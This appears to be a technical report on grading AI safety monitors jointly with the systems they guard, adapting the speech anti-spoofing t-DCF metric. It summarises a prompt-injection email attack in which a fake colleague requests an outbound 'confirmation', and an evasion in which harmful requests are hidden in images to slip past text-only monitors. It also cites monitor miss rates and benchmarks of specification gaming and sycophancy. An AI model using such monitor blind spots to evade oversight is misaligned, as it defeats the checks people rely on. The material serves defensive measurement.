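# Scoring AI safety monitors jointly with the systems they guard

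## Monitors, the systems they guard and the two ways a monitor errs

An AI safety monitor is a separate check on an AI system (the guarded system). It inspects what that system reads, writes or does, and passes, flags or blocks each item. Developers attach monitors to AI products such as email assistants and coding agents, and they usually grade a monitor by itself, by how well it separates bad cases from good ones on a test set. In use, though, harm happens only when the guarded system does something harmful and the monitor lets it pass. Joint scoring grades the results the two systems produce together. Researchers in voice anti-spoofing, who protect speaker recognition from fake speech, already score their detectors this way, with the tandem detection cost function.

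A user asks an email assistant to summarise the latest messages, one of which contains instructions that a stranger hopes the assistant will follow. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message its user had not asked for. One successful entry looked like a note from a stressed colleague who wanted a "confirmation" sent to an outside contact and offered pizza and beer in return. In most versions of the contest, a detector also screened the email.

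The organisers logged what the assistant did even when a detector had flagged the email, so there are counts for every combination of the two. In the main phase, detectors flagged about 183,000 emails. In some 149,000 of those cases the assistant didn't try to send anything, so the flag made no difference to safety. In the other 34,000 it did try, and the flag stopped the attack. Detectors missed the attack in about 180,000 other emails, and the assistant didn't act on roughly 173,000 of them. The remaining 7,200 triggered the sending tool. Harm is possible only in this last group, and only about 3,000 of those emails produced the address and text that the attacker wanted.

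In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) examined the submissions from both phases of the contest. They found that 46.80% got past the defences without triggering any tool call, while 0.72% completed the attack. These figures don't yield a detection rate, because the submissions that got past may include emails that no detector screened. One of the contest's five defences, spotlighting, only marks up the email text so that the model will treat it as data, and it flags nothing. Participants also faced no penalty for failed attempts, which probably explains some of the submissions that triggered no tool call.

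Those emails were all attacks, but most of what a working assistant reads is ordinary, and a detector can make mistakes there too. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran detectors on the text that an agent's tools return to it. One detector, PIGuard, gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a banking tool's reply that the user's password had been updated. If the deployment drops whatever the detector flags, the user's task fails even though there was no attack.

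### Where monitors sit and what a flag does

Many monitors are small text classifiers like PIGuard. Others are general-purpose language models prompted with what to look for, and some are plain rules, such as a list of tools that an agent may always use. A less common kind reads the guarded model's internal activations. TaskTracker, one of the detectors in the email contest, compares the activations before and after the model processes the outside text, and a simple classifier uses the difference to detect whether the model has drifted from the user's task.

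The email detector monitors the input, as do the classifiers that Google puts in front of Gemini, its AI assistant, to scan a user's emails and files for malicious instructions. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Gemini withholds its response if all of the material looks malicious, leaves out the offending parts if only some of it does, and otherwise answers as usual. Google explains on its help pages that the user sees a security warning in the first two cases.

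Monitors can also check a system's outputs. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents, describes output checks that validate or redact a final answer and tool checks that inspect the arguments of an action. For sensitive actions, such as cancelling an order, the developer can pause the run until a person approves. In OpenAI's toolkit, an input check covers only the first agent in a chain and an output check covers only the agent that writes the final answer, so a developer who relies on those two checks alone leaves everything in between unscreened.

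Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses monitors in several positions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which automatic checks replace most of the approvals a user would otherwise click through. A probe scans the files and web pages the agent reads. If something looks like a prompt injection, the probe adds a warning to the agent's context but still delivers the text. A second monitor, a language model, judges riskier actions before they run. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and tries another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. When the agent delegates part of a job to a subagent, a monitor reviews the subagent's full history of actions before the results come back. If this monitor flags something, it adds a warning but doesn't discard anything.

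A monitor that reads the full record of a run doesn't have to intervene. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used one to count how often models cheated in its evaluations. In that use, a miss causes an undercount and a false alarm is a wrong accusation of cheating, but neither lets an attack through or interrupts anyone's work.

### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

A miss is a bad case that the monitor lets through, and a false alarm is a good case that it flags or blocks. The miss rate is the share of bad cases that are missed, and the false alarm rate is the share of good cases that are flagged or blocked. Neither rate includes the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are bad.

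Most detectors score each item, and someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which the monitor switches from passing items to flagging them. The table gives invented counts for one detector at three thresholds. The detector screens 10,000 emails, of which 100 contain a planted instruction, a base rate of 1%.

| Threshold | Planted emails passed (misses) | Ordinary emails flagged (false alarms) | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
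|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 of 100 | 1,980 of 9,900 | 2% | 20% |
| Middle | 8 of 100 | 792 of 9,900 | 8% | 8% |
| High | 30 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 30% | 1% |

Only the detector's threshold changes from row to row. Plotting one error rate against the other at every possible threshold gives a curve, and a better detector's curve runs closer to zero on both axes. In one of Liu's test sets, for example, PIGuard at its default threshold caught nearly three quarters of the planted instructions but also flagged 20% of the harmless tool outputs. With the threshold raised to keep false alarms at 1%, it caught only 2.1% of the planted instructions.

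People who compare detectors often summarize the curve with a single number. The equal error rate, or EER, is the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. In the table, it is 8% (the middle row). Another common summary is the area under the curve of detections against false alarms, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one (ties count half). Liu prefers to report the detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate of 1%, because a monitor that screens everything an agent reads will see far more good cases than bad ones.

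That matters because the base rate is low. At the middle threshold, the invented detector flags 884 emails, and only 92 of them carry a planted instruction, so about nine flags in ten are wrong. If half of all emails were attacks, about 92% of the same detector's flags at that threshold would be correct. Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that a monitor gets right, is an even worse guide. A monitor that never flagged anything would be correct on about 99% of these emails, which is higher than the accuracy of any of the three rows in the table.

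A deployed monitor doesn't have to run near its equal error rate either. Anthropic tested Claude Code's action monitor on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees' agents and found that it blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions. The monitor missed 17% of a separate set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. That set is small, so the miss rate is rough, but the company had clearly accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions. Hashmi and colleagues set two thresholds for the same risk score, a looser one for sending emails to review and a stricter one for blocking a tool action or asking the user to confirm it.

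### How researchers grade a monitor

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models as monitors, is a good example of the usual method. Each model receives a task and another model's response to it, sometimes with that other model's reasoning, and must decide whether the response contains misbehaviour. The 3,010 test samples come in pairs, with one bad and one benign response for each task. The score consists of a miss rate and a false alarm rate, as defined above.

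The samples cover three kinds of misbehaviour, and much of the work went into getting the labels right. Safety and permission violations include harmful answers and insecure code, each paired with an acceptable answer to the same request. For sycophancy and bias, the researchers took questions with known answers and added a misleading hint, such as a user's confident claim that the answer is D. To exclude ordinary errors, they kept a sample only if the model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the wrong answer with it. Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole in how a task is set up or graded. The researchers wrote loopholes or tempting incentives into the prompts, and two reviewers had to agree that the response had gamed the task.

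Yang and colleagues tested 22 models, most of them from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is dated. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to around 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, roughly as if many of them sat at different points on similar trade-off curves. But the correlation was moderate (−0.54), and some models were better overall. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast kept both error rates fairly low, while many models did worse than some other model on both.

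The models answered yes or no, so there was no score on which to set a threshold. Changing the prompt had much the same effect as moving one. When the researchers told the monitor to quote evidence for its verdict, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 7% of the misbehaviour instead of 15%, but its false alarms rose from 36% to 58%. Of the four models with published figures for this comparison, three reduced one error but increased the other, and Qwen3-14B improved a little on both.

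Results also varied with the type of misbehaviour. Across the models, safety violations were the easiest to catch and sycophancy was often missed, perhaps because it distorts the reasoning without leaving any single sentence that is clearly wrong. But GPT-4o-mini, with the plain yes-or-no prompt, missed 49% of the safety violations and only 29% of the sycophancy. Yang and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of unsafe code, and its miss rate on that category fell from 59% to zero with few false alarms. The same training raised its miss rate on specification gaming in code to 86%.

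All of this describes the monitor alone. The benchmark's bad responses came from existing datasets and from models such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, often under prompts designed to draw out misbehaviour. The score doesn't account for how often another system would behave that way with its own users. For input monitors, it also leaves out whether the agent would follow a planted instruction, and the instruction has no effect unless the agent follows it. A guarded system's susceptibility is the share of bad cases in which it would do harm without a monitor, and this share can differ enormously between systems.

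Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 72 injection scenarios, ten times each, against coding agents with and without their automatic checks. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded with the checks off and 5.83% with them on. Against Anthropic's latest models, an average of 0.09% succeeded with the checks off and none with them on. The two companies' monitors differ, so these results can't be used to rank them. But Anthropic's monitor had almost nothing to prevent in this test, however accurate it was.

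Lost work also depends on the surrounding system. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the clean tool outputs from one set of simulated tasks. In Liu's setting a single flag stops a task, so PIGuard would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks. In Claude Code a false alarm usually leads to one retry. A developer who knows a monitor's exact miss rate and false alarm rate still has to find out how much harm and lost work will remain once the monitor is attached to a given system.

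## The tandem cost used in voice anti-spoofing

A bank that lets customers log in by voice needs a speaker verifier. Each customer records a speech sample when they sign up, and on later calls the verifier compares the caller's voice with that sample. It scores the match and accepts the caller if the score is above a threshold. A good verifier rarely confuses two people who speak in their own voices, but it is much easier to fool with spoofing. A fraudster might play back a recording of the customer, generate speech with a text-to-speech system, or use voice conversion software, which makes one person's speech sound like another's.

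The usual defence is a second system, which speech researchers call a countermeasure, that checks only whether the audio is genuine human speech. In the standard arrangement, the countermeasure screens each call first and passes on whatever seems genuine. The verifier then decides whether the voice belongs to the customer. The countermeasure is therefore the monitor, and the verifier is the system it guards.

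Speech researchers use "miss" and "false alarm" the other way round from people who work on AI monitors, because they treat genuine speech as the thing to detect. A countermeasure "misses" when it rejects genuine speech, which for a monitor is a false alarm, and raises a "false alarm" when it lets a spoof through, which for a monitor is a miss. Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2015), in *ASVspoof 2015*, chose this convention to match the speaker recognition evaluations of NIST, the US standards institute. It's easiest to avoid both terms and talk about genuine speech rejected and spoofs passed.

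### Why the first challenges graded countermeasures alone

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges in which research teams submit countermeasures to be ranked on a common set of recordings. The 2015 challenge covered synthetic and converted speech. The next one covered replayed recordings, as Kinnunen, Sahidullah and colleagues describe in *The ASVspoof 2017 Challenge*. In both, the organisers ranked the countermeasures by equal error rate and left the verifier out.

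They had practical reasons. Researchers had often built their attacks with full knowledge of one verifier, and their countermeasures with full knowledge of those attacks. In *ASVspoof 2015*, the plan for the first challenge, Wu, Kinnunen and colleagues (2014) suspected that this had exaggerated both the threat and the quality of the defences. They wanted an independent test on shared data. They also wanted people from outside speaker recognition to take part, and a team that only had to detect fakes didn't need to know how to build a verifier. Sixteen teams entered in 2015 and almost fifty in 2017.

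Scoring the countermeasure alone was also meant to make comparisons fair. Wu, Yamagishi and colleagues (2016), in *ASVspoof*, noted that a countermeasure can be combined with a verifier in several ways. If each team built a complete system, it would be hard to tell whether a good result came from the countermeasure or from how the team combined the two. The equal error rate was also simple to use, since teams could submit raw scores without choosing a threshold. But the researchers wrote that the effect on the verifier mattered most in the end, and they were already considering a second metric that would include it.

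The equal error rate for spoofing detectors left out how much each attack threatened the verifier, which varied widely in the 2015 data. The organisers tested an ordinary verifier on the challenge's ten kinds of attack. Its equal error rate was 0.42% against impostors who used their own voices. A very simple voice conversion, which only shifted the slope of the sound spectrum, raised the rate to just 0.87%. Speech from MaryTTS, an open-source text-to-speech program, raised it to 45.79%, so the verifier could barely distinguish those fakes from real customers. Wu, Yamagishi and colleagues tested a second verifier, which had much the same trouble with MaryTTS and almost none with the simple conversion.

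The ranking gave all ten attacks equal weight, so a team could gain as much by catching more speech from the simple conversion, which the verifier would mostly have rejected anyway, as by catching more speech from MaryTTS.

Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *t-DCF*, made this a central argument for a new metric. In their example, a fake sounds natural but not much like the customer. A countermeasure would probably pass it, but this would do little damage because the verifier would reject the voice as the wrong person's. Passing a fake that the verifier almost always accepts would do much more damage. They also argued that the equal error rate is a poor fit for a bank, where nearly all callers are genuine customers. They proposed instead the tandem detection cost function, or t-DCF, which is the average cost of the errors that the countermeasure and the verifier make together.

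### Three kinds of trial and four errors

A trial is one attempt to log in, and there are three kinds. In a target trial, the caller is the customer. In a nontarget trial, someone else claims to be the customer but doesn't try to imitate the customer's voice. A spoof trial uses fake or replayed speech. The pair of systems should accept target trials and reject the other two kinds.

Neither system can do this alone. The verifier separates targets from nontargets but often mistakes spoofs for targets. The countermeasure separates genuine speech from spoofs but can't tell a target from a nontarget, because both are real people talking. Each trial can end in three ways, which gives nine combinations:

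| What the two systems do | Target | Nontarget | Spoof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countermeasure rejects | **Error:** customer turned away | Correct | Correct |
| Countermeasure passes, verifier rejects | **Error:** customer turned away | Correct | Correct |
| Both accept | Correct | **Error:** impostor let in | **Error:** fraudster let in |

Two of the correct outcomes involve a mistake by one system. The countermeasure may reject a nontarget because it mistakes a real voice for a fake, or the verifier may reject a spoof that the countermeasure missed. A test of the mistaken system alone could count the error, but the joint cost is zero because the bank has kept out someone it wanted to keep out.

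The verifier could also run first, or the two systems could run side by side. The caller gets in only if both accept, so the arrangement doesn't change who gets in. Running one system first mainly saves computing, because the other doesn't have to process the calls that the first rejects.

### The cost formula

NIST has graded speaker verifiers by expected cost since 1996. Its detection cost function covers two kinds of trial, target and nontarget, each with one possible error. For each kind, it multiplies how often such trials occur, how often the verifier gets them wrong and how much the error costs. The two products add up to the average cost per trial. Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues extended the method to spoofs and to a second system.

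The formula uses the following quantities. This report replaces the published symbols with simpler letters because the originals are longer and use the reversed meanings of "miss" and "false alarm".

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T, N, S | Shares of trials that are targets, nontargets and spoofs (they add up to 1) |
| cT | Cost of rejecting a target |
| cN, cS | Cost of accepting a nontarget, cost of accepting a spoof |
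| vT | Share of targets that the verifier rejects |
| vN, vS | Share of nontargets and share of spoofs that the verifier accepts |
| g | Share of genuine speech that the countermeasure rejects |
| p | Share of spoofs that the countermeasure passes |

The countermeasure rejects a share g of the targets. It passes the other 1 − g, and the verifier rejects a share vT of those. Together they reject g + (1 − g) × vT of all targets. Multiplying this share by T and cT gives the cost of lost customers.

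A nontarget gets in only if the countermeasure classifies the speech as genuine, which happens in a share 1 − g of cases, and the verifier accepts the caller as the customer, which happens in a share vN. The pair therefore accepts (1 − g) × vN of the nontargets. The same g applies to targets and nontargets because the countermeasure isn't built to distinguish them.

A spoof gets in only if it fools both systems, so the pair accepts p × vS of the spoofs. Multiplying the two rates assumes conditional independence: among spoofs, whether one system errs says nothing about whether the other does. Adding the three costs gives the full formula:

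t-DCF = T × cT × [g + (1 − g) × vT] + N × cN × (1 − g) × vN + S × cS × p × vS

If there are no spoofs and the countermeasure passes everything, S and g are both zero and the formula reduces to NIST's original cost. If the countermeasure rejects everything, g is 1 and p is 0, so the verifier's error rates drop out and the cost is T × cT, as expected when every customer is turned away.

### The form for a fixed verifier

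Both systems have thresholds, so all five error rates can vary. Many people who build countermeasures can't adjust the verifier, though, and may not even have access to it. Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues (2020), in *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker Verification*, worked out a version for this situation. It treats the verifier's three error rates as known constants, which leaves only g and p to vary. Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms gives:

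t-DCF = C0 + C1 × g + C2 × p

C0 = T × cT × vT + N × cN × vN

C1 = T × cT − C0

C2 = S × cS × vS

C0 is the cost that would remain with a perfect countermeasure. It comes entirely from the verifier rejecting targets and accepting nontargets. Speech researchers call it the ASV (automatic speaker verification) floor.

C1 is the net cost of rejecting all genuine speech. The bank would lose every customer, at a cost of T × cT, but no genuine speech would reach the verifier, so the bank would save C0, the cost of the verifier's ordinary mistakes. C1 is therefore T × cT − C0. With a good verifier the saving is tiny. But C1 can be negative if the verifier accepts nearly everyone and the nontargets it lets in cost more than the targets are worth. In that case, even a countermeasure that rejected callers at random would reduce the total cost.

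C2 is the cost of passing spoofs. It depends on the verifier's susceptibility, vS, which is the share of spoofs the verifier would accept with no countermeasure in front of it. If vS is zero, C2 is also zero, and a countermeasure that rejects any genuine speech will normally make the combined system worse.

Susceptibility varies with the attack, so C2 does too. Kinnunen and colleagues plotted C2 for each attack in the 2019 challenge data. It varied widely among the synthetic and converted voices, which many groups had produced by different methods, and less among the replay attacks, which all came from one simulation. A single C2 for a whole test set is therefore an average over its attacks, and it may be far too low for the most dangerous ones.

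The ratio of C1 to C2 is the increase in the share of spoofs passed that would cancel the benefit of rejecting one percentage point less genuine speech. A change in this ratio can reverse the choice between two countermeasures. Suppose that T × cT is 0.9405, S × cS is 0.5 and C0 is about 0.01, so that C1 is 0.93. Countermeasure A rejects 1% of genuine speech and passes 6% of spoofs, while countermeasure B rejects 3% and passes 1%. If the verifier accepts 85% of spoofs, A adds 0.035 to the floor and B adds 0.032, so B is slightly better. If the verifier accepts only 10% of spoofs, A adds 0.012 and B adds 0.028, so A is clearly better.

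### Normalisation

A raw cost of 0.04 is hard to interpret because it depends on the units the bank uses to measure losses. Researchers therefore divide it by the cost of a trivial system that either accepts everyone or rejects everyone. A useful system has to do better than both. Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues compare these trivial systems to a door lock that opens with any key, even a burglar's, and one that never opens, even with the owner's key.

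With a fixed verifier, the trivial system is a countermeasure that either passes everything or rejects everything. Passing everything costs C0 + C2, and rejecting everything costs C0 + C1. The divisor is whichever of these is lower:

normalised t-DCF = (C0 + C1 × g + C2 × p) / (C0 + the smaller of C1 and C2)

A score of 1 means that the countermeasure is no better than the lower-cost of the two trivial ones, and a score above 1 means that it's worse. C2 is usually smaller than C1 because attacks are rare, and in that case the score is the cost with the countermeasure divided by the cost without it. A score of 0.2 then means that the countermeasure removes 80% of the expected cost. The score can reach zero only if the verifier also makes no ordinary mistakes.

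### A worked example

Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues imagine a bank where rejecting a customer costs 1 and accepting either kind of impostor costs 10. In one of their settings, 5% of trials are spoofs and 99% of the rest are targets, so the shares are 0.9405 for targets, 0.0095 for nontargets and 0.05 for spoofs. Suppose the verifier rejects 1% of targets and accepts 1% of nontargets, and the countermeasure rejects 2% of genuine speech and passes 2% of spoofs.

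100,000 login attempts then include 94,050 targets, 950 nontargets and 5,000 spoofs. The countermeasure rejects 1,881 targets, and the verifier rejects about 922 of the remaining 92,169. About nine nontargets get past both systems, at a cost of 10 each. The countermeasure also passes 100 spoofs, and the number that succeed depends on the verifier. The table compares a verifier that accepts 85% of spoofs with one that accepts 10%.

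| Cost per 100,000 attempts | Verifier accepts 85% of spoofs | Verifier accepts 10% of spoofs |
|---|---|---|
| Targets rejected by the countermeasure | 1,881 | 1,881 |
| Targets rejected by the verifier | 922 | 922 |
| Nontargets accepted | 93 | 93 |
| Spoofs accepted | 850 | 100 |
| **Total with the countermeasure** | **3,746** | **2,996** |
| Total without a countermeasure | 43,536 | 6,036 |
| **Normalised cost** | **0.086** | **0.50** |

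The constants give the same result. C0 is 0.0104 and C1 is 0.9301 for both verifiers. C2 is 0.425 for the susceptible verifier and 0.05 for the resistant one. With the susceptible verifier, the cost per attempt is 0.0104 + 0.9301 × 0.02 + 0.425 × 0.02, or 0.0375. If everything were passed, the cost would be 0.0104 + 0.425, or 0.4354. The ratio of the first cost to the second is 0.086.

The countermeasure has an equal error rate of 2% in both columns, but it removes 91% of the cost in one and only half in the other, where the resistant verifier leaves much less fraud to prevent. The countermeasure still rejects 1,881 customers there, and these rejections make up more than 60% of the remaining cost. If the verifier accepted fewer than about 3.8% of spoofs, the countermeasure at this threshold would add more cost than it removed, and the normalised score would rise above 1.

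The bank is less safe with the susceptible verifier, even though the normalised score is better (0.086 against 0.50). The total cost is higher (3,746 against 2,996), and more than eight times as many spoofs succeed. The normalised score measures how much the countermeasure improves on a given verifier, so it can't rank pairs that contain different verifiers.

For that comparison, Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues provide another divisor, which doesn't depend on the verifier's error rates. It is the cost of letting everyone in or keeping everyone out, whichever is lower, with the verifier's decisions ignored as well. Here, letting everyone in costs N × cN + S × cS = 0.595 per attempt, and keeping everyone out costs 0.9405. Dividing by 0.595 gives 0.063 for the pair with the susceptible verifier and 0.050 for the pair with the resistant one, so the pair with the lower cost gets the better score.

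### What changed between 2018 and 2020

The 2018 version of the formula assigned separate costs to each system's errors. The verifier had one cost for rejecting a target and another for accepting a nontarget, and the countermeasure had one for rejecting genuine speech and another for passing a spoof. The formula could therefore assign different costs to turning away the same bank customer, depending on which system rejected them.

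In the 2020 version, the costs belong to the joint decision. There are three of them: rejecting a target, accepting a nontarget and accepting a spoof. This makes better sense, because a customer who can't log in is equally inconvenienced whichever system was at fault. It also reduces the number of values that someone has to choose from six to five, namely three costs and two of the three shares of trials. (The 2020 paper gives the older number as seven, apparently because it includes the third share, which follows from the other two.)

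The change made no difference to the bank example. In 2018, Kinnunen and colleagues had given both systems the same costs, 1 for a rejected customer and 10 for an accepted impostor, and the two formulas are identical with those values.

The 2018 paper also offered a shortcut for researchers who hadn't tested their verifier on spoofs. They could assume the worst case, in which the verifier accepts spoofs as often as it accepts targets. A verifier that rejects 1% of targets would then accept 99% of spoofs. This assumption rarely understates the threat, but it can make a countermeasure look much more useful than it is. In the worked example, it gives a normalised score of 0.077, but if the verifier accepted only 10% of spoofs, the correct score would be 0.50. The fixed-verifier form in the 2020 paper uses the measured spoof acceptance rate instead.

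### Scoring a countermeasure without access to the verifier

To use the fixed-verifier form, a developer needs only three numbers about the verifier: the share of targets it rejects, the share of nontargets it accepts and the share of spoofs it accepts. The verifier's vendor or a challenge organiser can publish these without releasing the system. The developer combines them with the agreed costs and shares of trials to get C0, C1 and C2, and then needs only the countermeasure's test results.

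In the 2019 challenge, the t-DCF became the main metric and the equal error rate stayed on as a secondary one (Nautsch, Wang and colleagues, 2021, *ASVspoof 2019*). The 62 teams still built only countermeasures. The organisers ran a single verifier for everyone, with its threshold fixed at its equal error rate. They gave the teams its scores on the development recordings so that they could tune their countermeasures to it, but withheld its scores on the final test recordings. Each team's result was its minimum t-DCF, the cost at the best possible threshold for its countermeasure. The organisers could find that threshold only because they knew which recordings were fake.

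This kept the advantages of the earlier challenges. Teams didn't need to know much about speaker verification, and every countermeasure was scored with the same verifier, so differences in score came from the countermeasures. The joint metric therefore didn't require teams to develop a countermeasure and a verifier together, which had been one of the main worries in 2015.

The original 2019 rankings used a slightly different formula, which left out C0 and kept separate costs for each system. Nautsch and colleagues later restored C0 and switched to costs for joint decisions. They found that this changed the scale of the scores but had a negligible effect on the order of the teams, as expected, since C0 is the same for every countermeasure that works with the same verifier. Leaving C0 out of both the numerator and denominator would lower the score in the worked example from 0.086 to 0.064,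 which makes the countermeasure look better.

The next challenge, described in *ASVspoof 2021* (2021), kept C0 in the formula. The verifier made different numbers of errors on the progress and final evaluation recordings, so C0, C1 and C2 changed between the two phases. This also changed the best balance between rejecting genuine speech and passing spoofs. The organisers accepted this "moving target" as a fair reflection of how the two systems work together. They went back to the equal error rate for a new task on deepfake speech, which involved no verifier.

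In a challenge the attacks are already on file, so anyone with the verifier can measure how many it accepts, but a bank doesn't know which attacks will come next. This limits how far it can rely on the three published numbers. As Kinnunen, Delgado and colleagues acknowledge, the fixed-verifier cost applies to particular attacks whose effect on the verifier is known. A new voice-cloning tool could raise vS from 10% to 85% even if the verifier and countermeasure stay the same, and a threshold that suited the old value might then let far too many spoofs through.

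## Applying the tandem cost to an AI system and its monitor

No published work appears to apply the t-DCF to AI monitors, so the formula below is an adaptation. The metric is not specific to speech. As Kinnunen and colleagues point out, it needs only the two systems' scores or decisions, plus costs chosen by someone who knows the application.

Researchers already use parts of this approach for AI. *SoK* (2025), a review of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), measures the share of attacks that succeed against the model and the guardrail together. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) adds up the cost of an agent's own decisions, the cost of passing some of them to a person, and a penalty for each error the agent makes unsupervised. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) weighs the benefit of detections against the costs of false alarms and of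 running the monitor, but it evaluates the monitor alone. The adapted t-DCF combines attack rates, costs and the guarded system's own weaknesses in one number.

### The adapted formula

A legitimate task corresponds to a target trial. The system and its monitor should let it succeed, just as the bank should let in its customer. Attacks correspond to spoofs, as do situations in which the system might misbehave without an attacker. Ordinary mistakes correspond only loosely to nontargets.

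| Voice login | AI system and its monitor | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trials that are targets | Share of cases that are legitimate tasks | T |
| Cost of rejecting a target | Cost of a lost task | cT |
| Verifier rejects a target | System fails at a legitimate task | e |
| Countermeasure rejects genuine speech | Monitor stops a task the system would have done well | f |
| Share of trials that are spoofs | Share of cases that are bad, for each kind k | Bk |
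| Cost of accepting a spoof | Cost of harm | Hk |
| Verifier accepts a spoof | System would do harm (susceptibility) | gk |
| Countermeasure passes a spoof | Monitor misses a case in which the system would do harm | mk |

The letter g stood for rejected genuine speech in the speech formula. From here on it means susceptibility. The expected cost per case is:

T × cT × [e + (1 − e) × f] + the sum over all kinds k of Bk × Hk × gk × mk

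The system alone fails at a share e of legitimate tasks, and the monitor stops a share f of the rest. For each kind k of bad case, harm occurs if the system would do it (gk) and the monitor then misses it (mk).

The speech formula assumes that the two systems' errors are independent. Here the products are exact without that assumption, because f covers only tasks that the system would have done well and m covers only bad cases in which it would have done harm. Using a benchmark's miss rate for m requires assuming independence again, because that rate covers all bad cases.

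A developer can measure g and m by letting the monitor record its verdicts without blocking anything, then checking what the system did. The organisers of the email contest did this, and their counts put g at about 11% if every attempt to send a message counts as harm. The detectors missed about 17% of the emails that led to an attempt, which is m, compared with about 50% of all the emails.

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran a similar check on three released detectors. Biswas had two small open models summarise documents containing planted instructions, with no other defence in place. For some attacks, a program checked whether the model had obeyed, for example by looking for emoji or text in another language, and a separate language model judged the others. Biswas also ran the models on clean documents and subtracted the rate at which they showed the same behaviours without planted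 instructions.

### Two monitors compared

Suppose an assistant handles a million cases, of which 1,000 are bad. Half of the bad cases are crude attacks and half are refined attacks. Without a monitor, the crude attacks would succeed 2% of the time and the refined ones 60% of the time. Monitor A misses 1% of the crude attacks and 30% of the refined ones. Monitor B misses 30% of the crude attacks and 10% of the refined ones.

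Both monitors stop 1% of legitimate tasks, and the assistant would complete all of them without a monitor (e = 0). One harmful outcome counts as much as 1,000 lost tasks. Within each kind of attack, each monitor is as likely to miss an attack that would succeed as one that would fail.

| Per million cases | No monitor | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude attacks missed (of 500) | 500 | 5 | 150 |
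| Refined attacks missed (of 500) | 500 | 150 | 50 |
| **Standalone miss rate** | 100% | 15.5% | 20% |
| Crude attacks that do harm | 10 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Refined attacks that do harm | 300 | 90 | 30 |
| **Share of bad cases that end in harm** | 31% | 9.0% | 3.3% |
| Legitimate tasks lost | 0 | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| **Expected cost per case, in lost tasks** | 0.31 | 0.100 | 0.043 |

Monitor A has the lower standalone miss rate, but it lets through nearly three times as much harm. It is best at catching crude attacks, almost all of which the assistant resists anyway.

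Averaging over the two kinds of attack would hide this. Multiplying the average susceptibility of 31% by the standalone miss rates gives 4.8% harm for A and 6.2% for B, which wrongly ranks A as safer. The ranking also depends on the mix of attacks. If fewer than about 4.6% of the bad cases were refined, A would let through less harm than B.

If the assistant is fixed, each kind of attack has a constant weight, Bk × Hk × gk, which multiplies the monitor's miss rate. The weight is 0.01 for crude attacks and 0.30 for refined ones, so an extra percentage point of misses on refined attacks adds thirty times as much to the tandem cost. The assistant's owner could publish these weights, as a verifier's vendor can publish its error rates. A scores 0.32 and B scores 0.14 after dividing by the tandem cost of letting everything pass (0.31).

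A real monitor's performance can vary this much between kinds of attack. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) gave one language model two monitoring prompts, the first for judging whether the tasks in a conversation added up to something harmful and the second for judging the agent's latest action. Both prompts worked well when a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, with areas under the curve of 0.96 and 0.95. On prompt injections, the first prompt did barely better than chance (0.52), while the second was nearly perfect (0.985).

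Susceptibility varies just as widely. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) hid harmful requests from two text-only monitors by putting the words in an image. Neither monitor blocked any of the 100 requests, so both had a miss rate of 100%. With these monitors in place, Qwen3-VL-8B, which refuses most of these requests by itself, gave harmful answers to 4% of them, and Pixtral-12B to about 60%. A monitor that could read images reduced Pixtral's figure to 2%. It could lower Qwen's by much less, because Qwen gave harmful answers to only 6% of the requests with no monitor.

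### Ordinary mistakes

Nontargets are a separate kind of trial, but an agent's ordinary mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, happen during legitimate tasks. Nobody can separate these tasks beforehand, because they look like any others until the agent errs.

A mistake that only spoils the task belongs in e, but one that does further damage needs its own term in the sum, where g is the share of legitimate tasks in which the agent would do such damage. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, has a scale from 0 to 100 that could help separate the two kinds of mistake. A score of 25 means a clumsy but harmless approach, and 50 means partly harmful behaviour. A developer could count scores of 50 or more as harm and lower scores as, at worst, a lost task.

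The formula also assumes that a task the system would have failed is lost whether or not the monitor flags it. That is too pessimistic if a flag leads to a fresh attempt. Let d be the share of failing attempts that the monitor flags and r the chance that the new attempt succeeds. The share of legitimate tasks lost is then:

e × (1 − d × r) + (1 − e) × f × (1 − r)

In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) studied monitors that restart an agent when it seems likely to fail. They calculated that a monitor with 90% accuracy could lower the success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending only on how often the new attempt succeeds. The amended term gives the same range if half of all attempts would fail, the monitor judges 90% of each half correctly, and r varies from zero to 80%.

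### Open-ended actions

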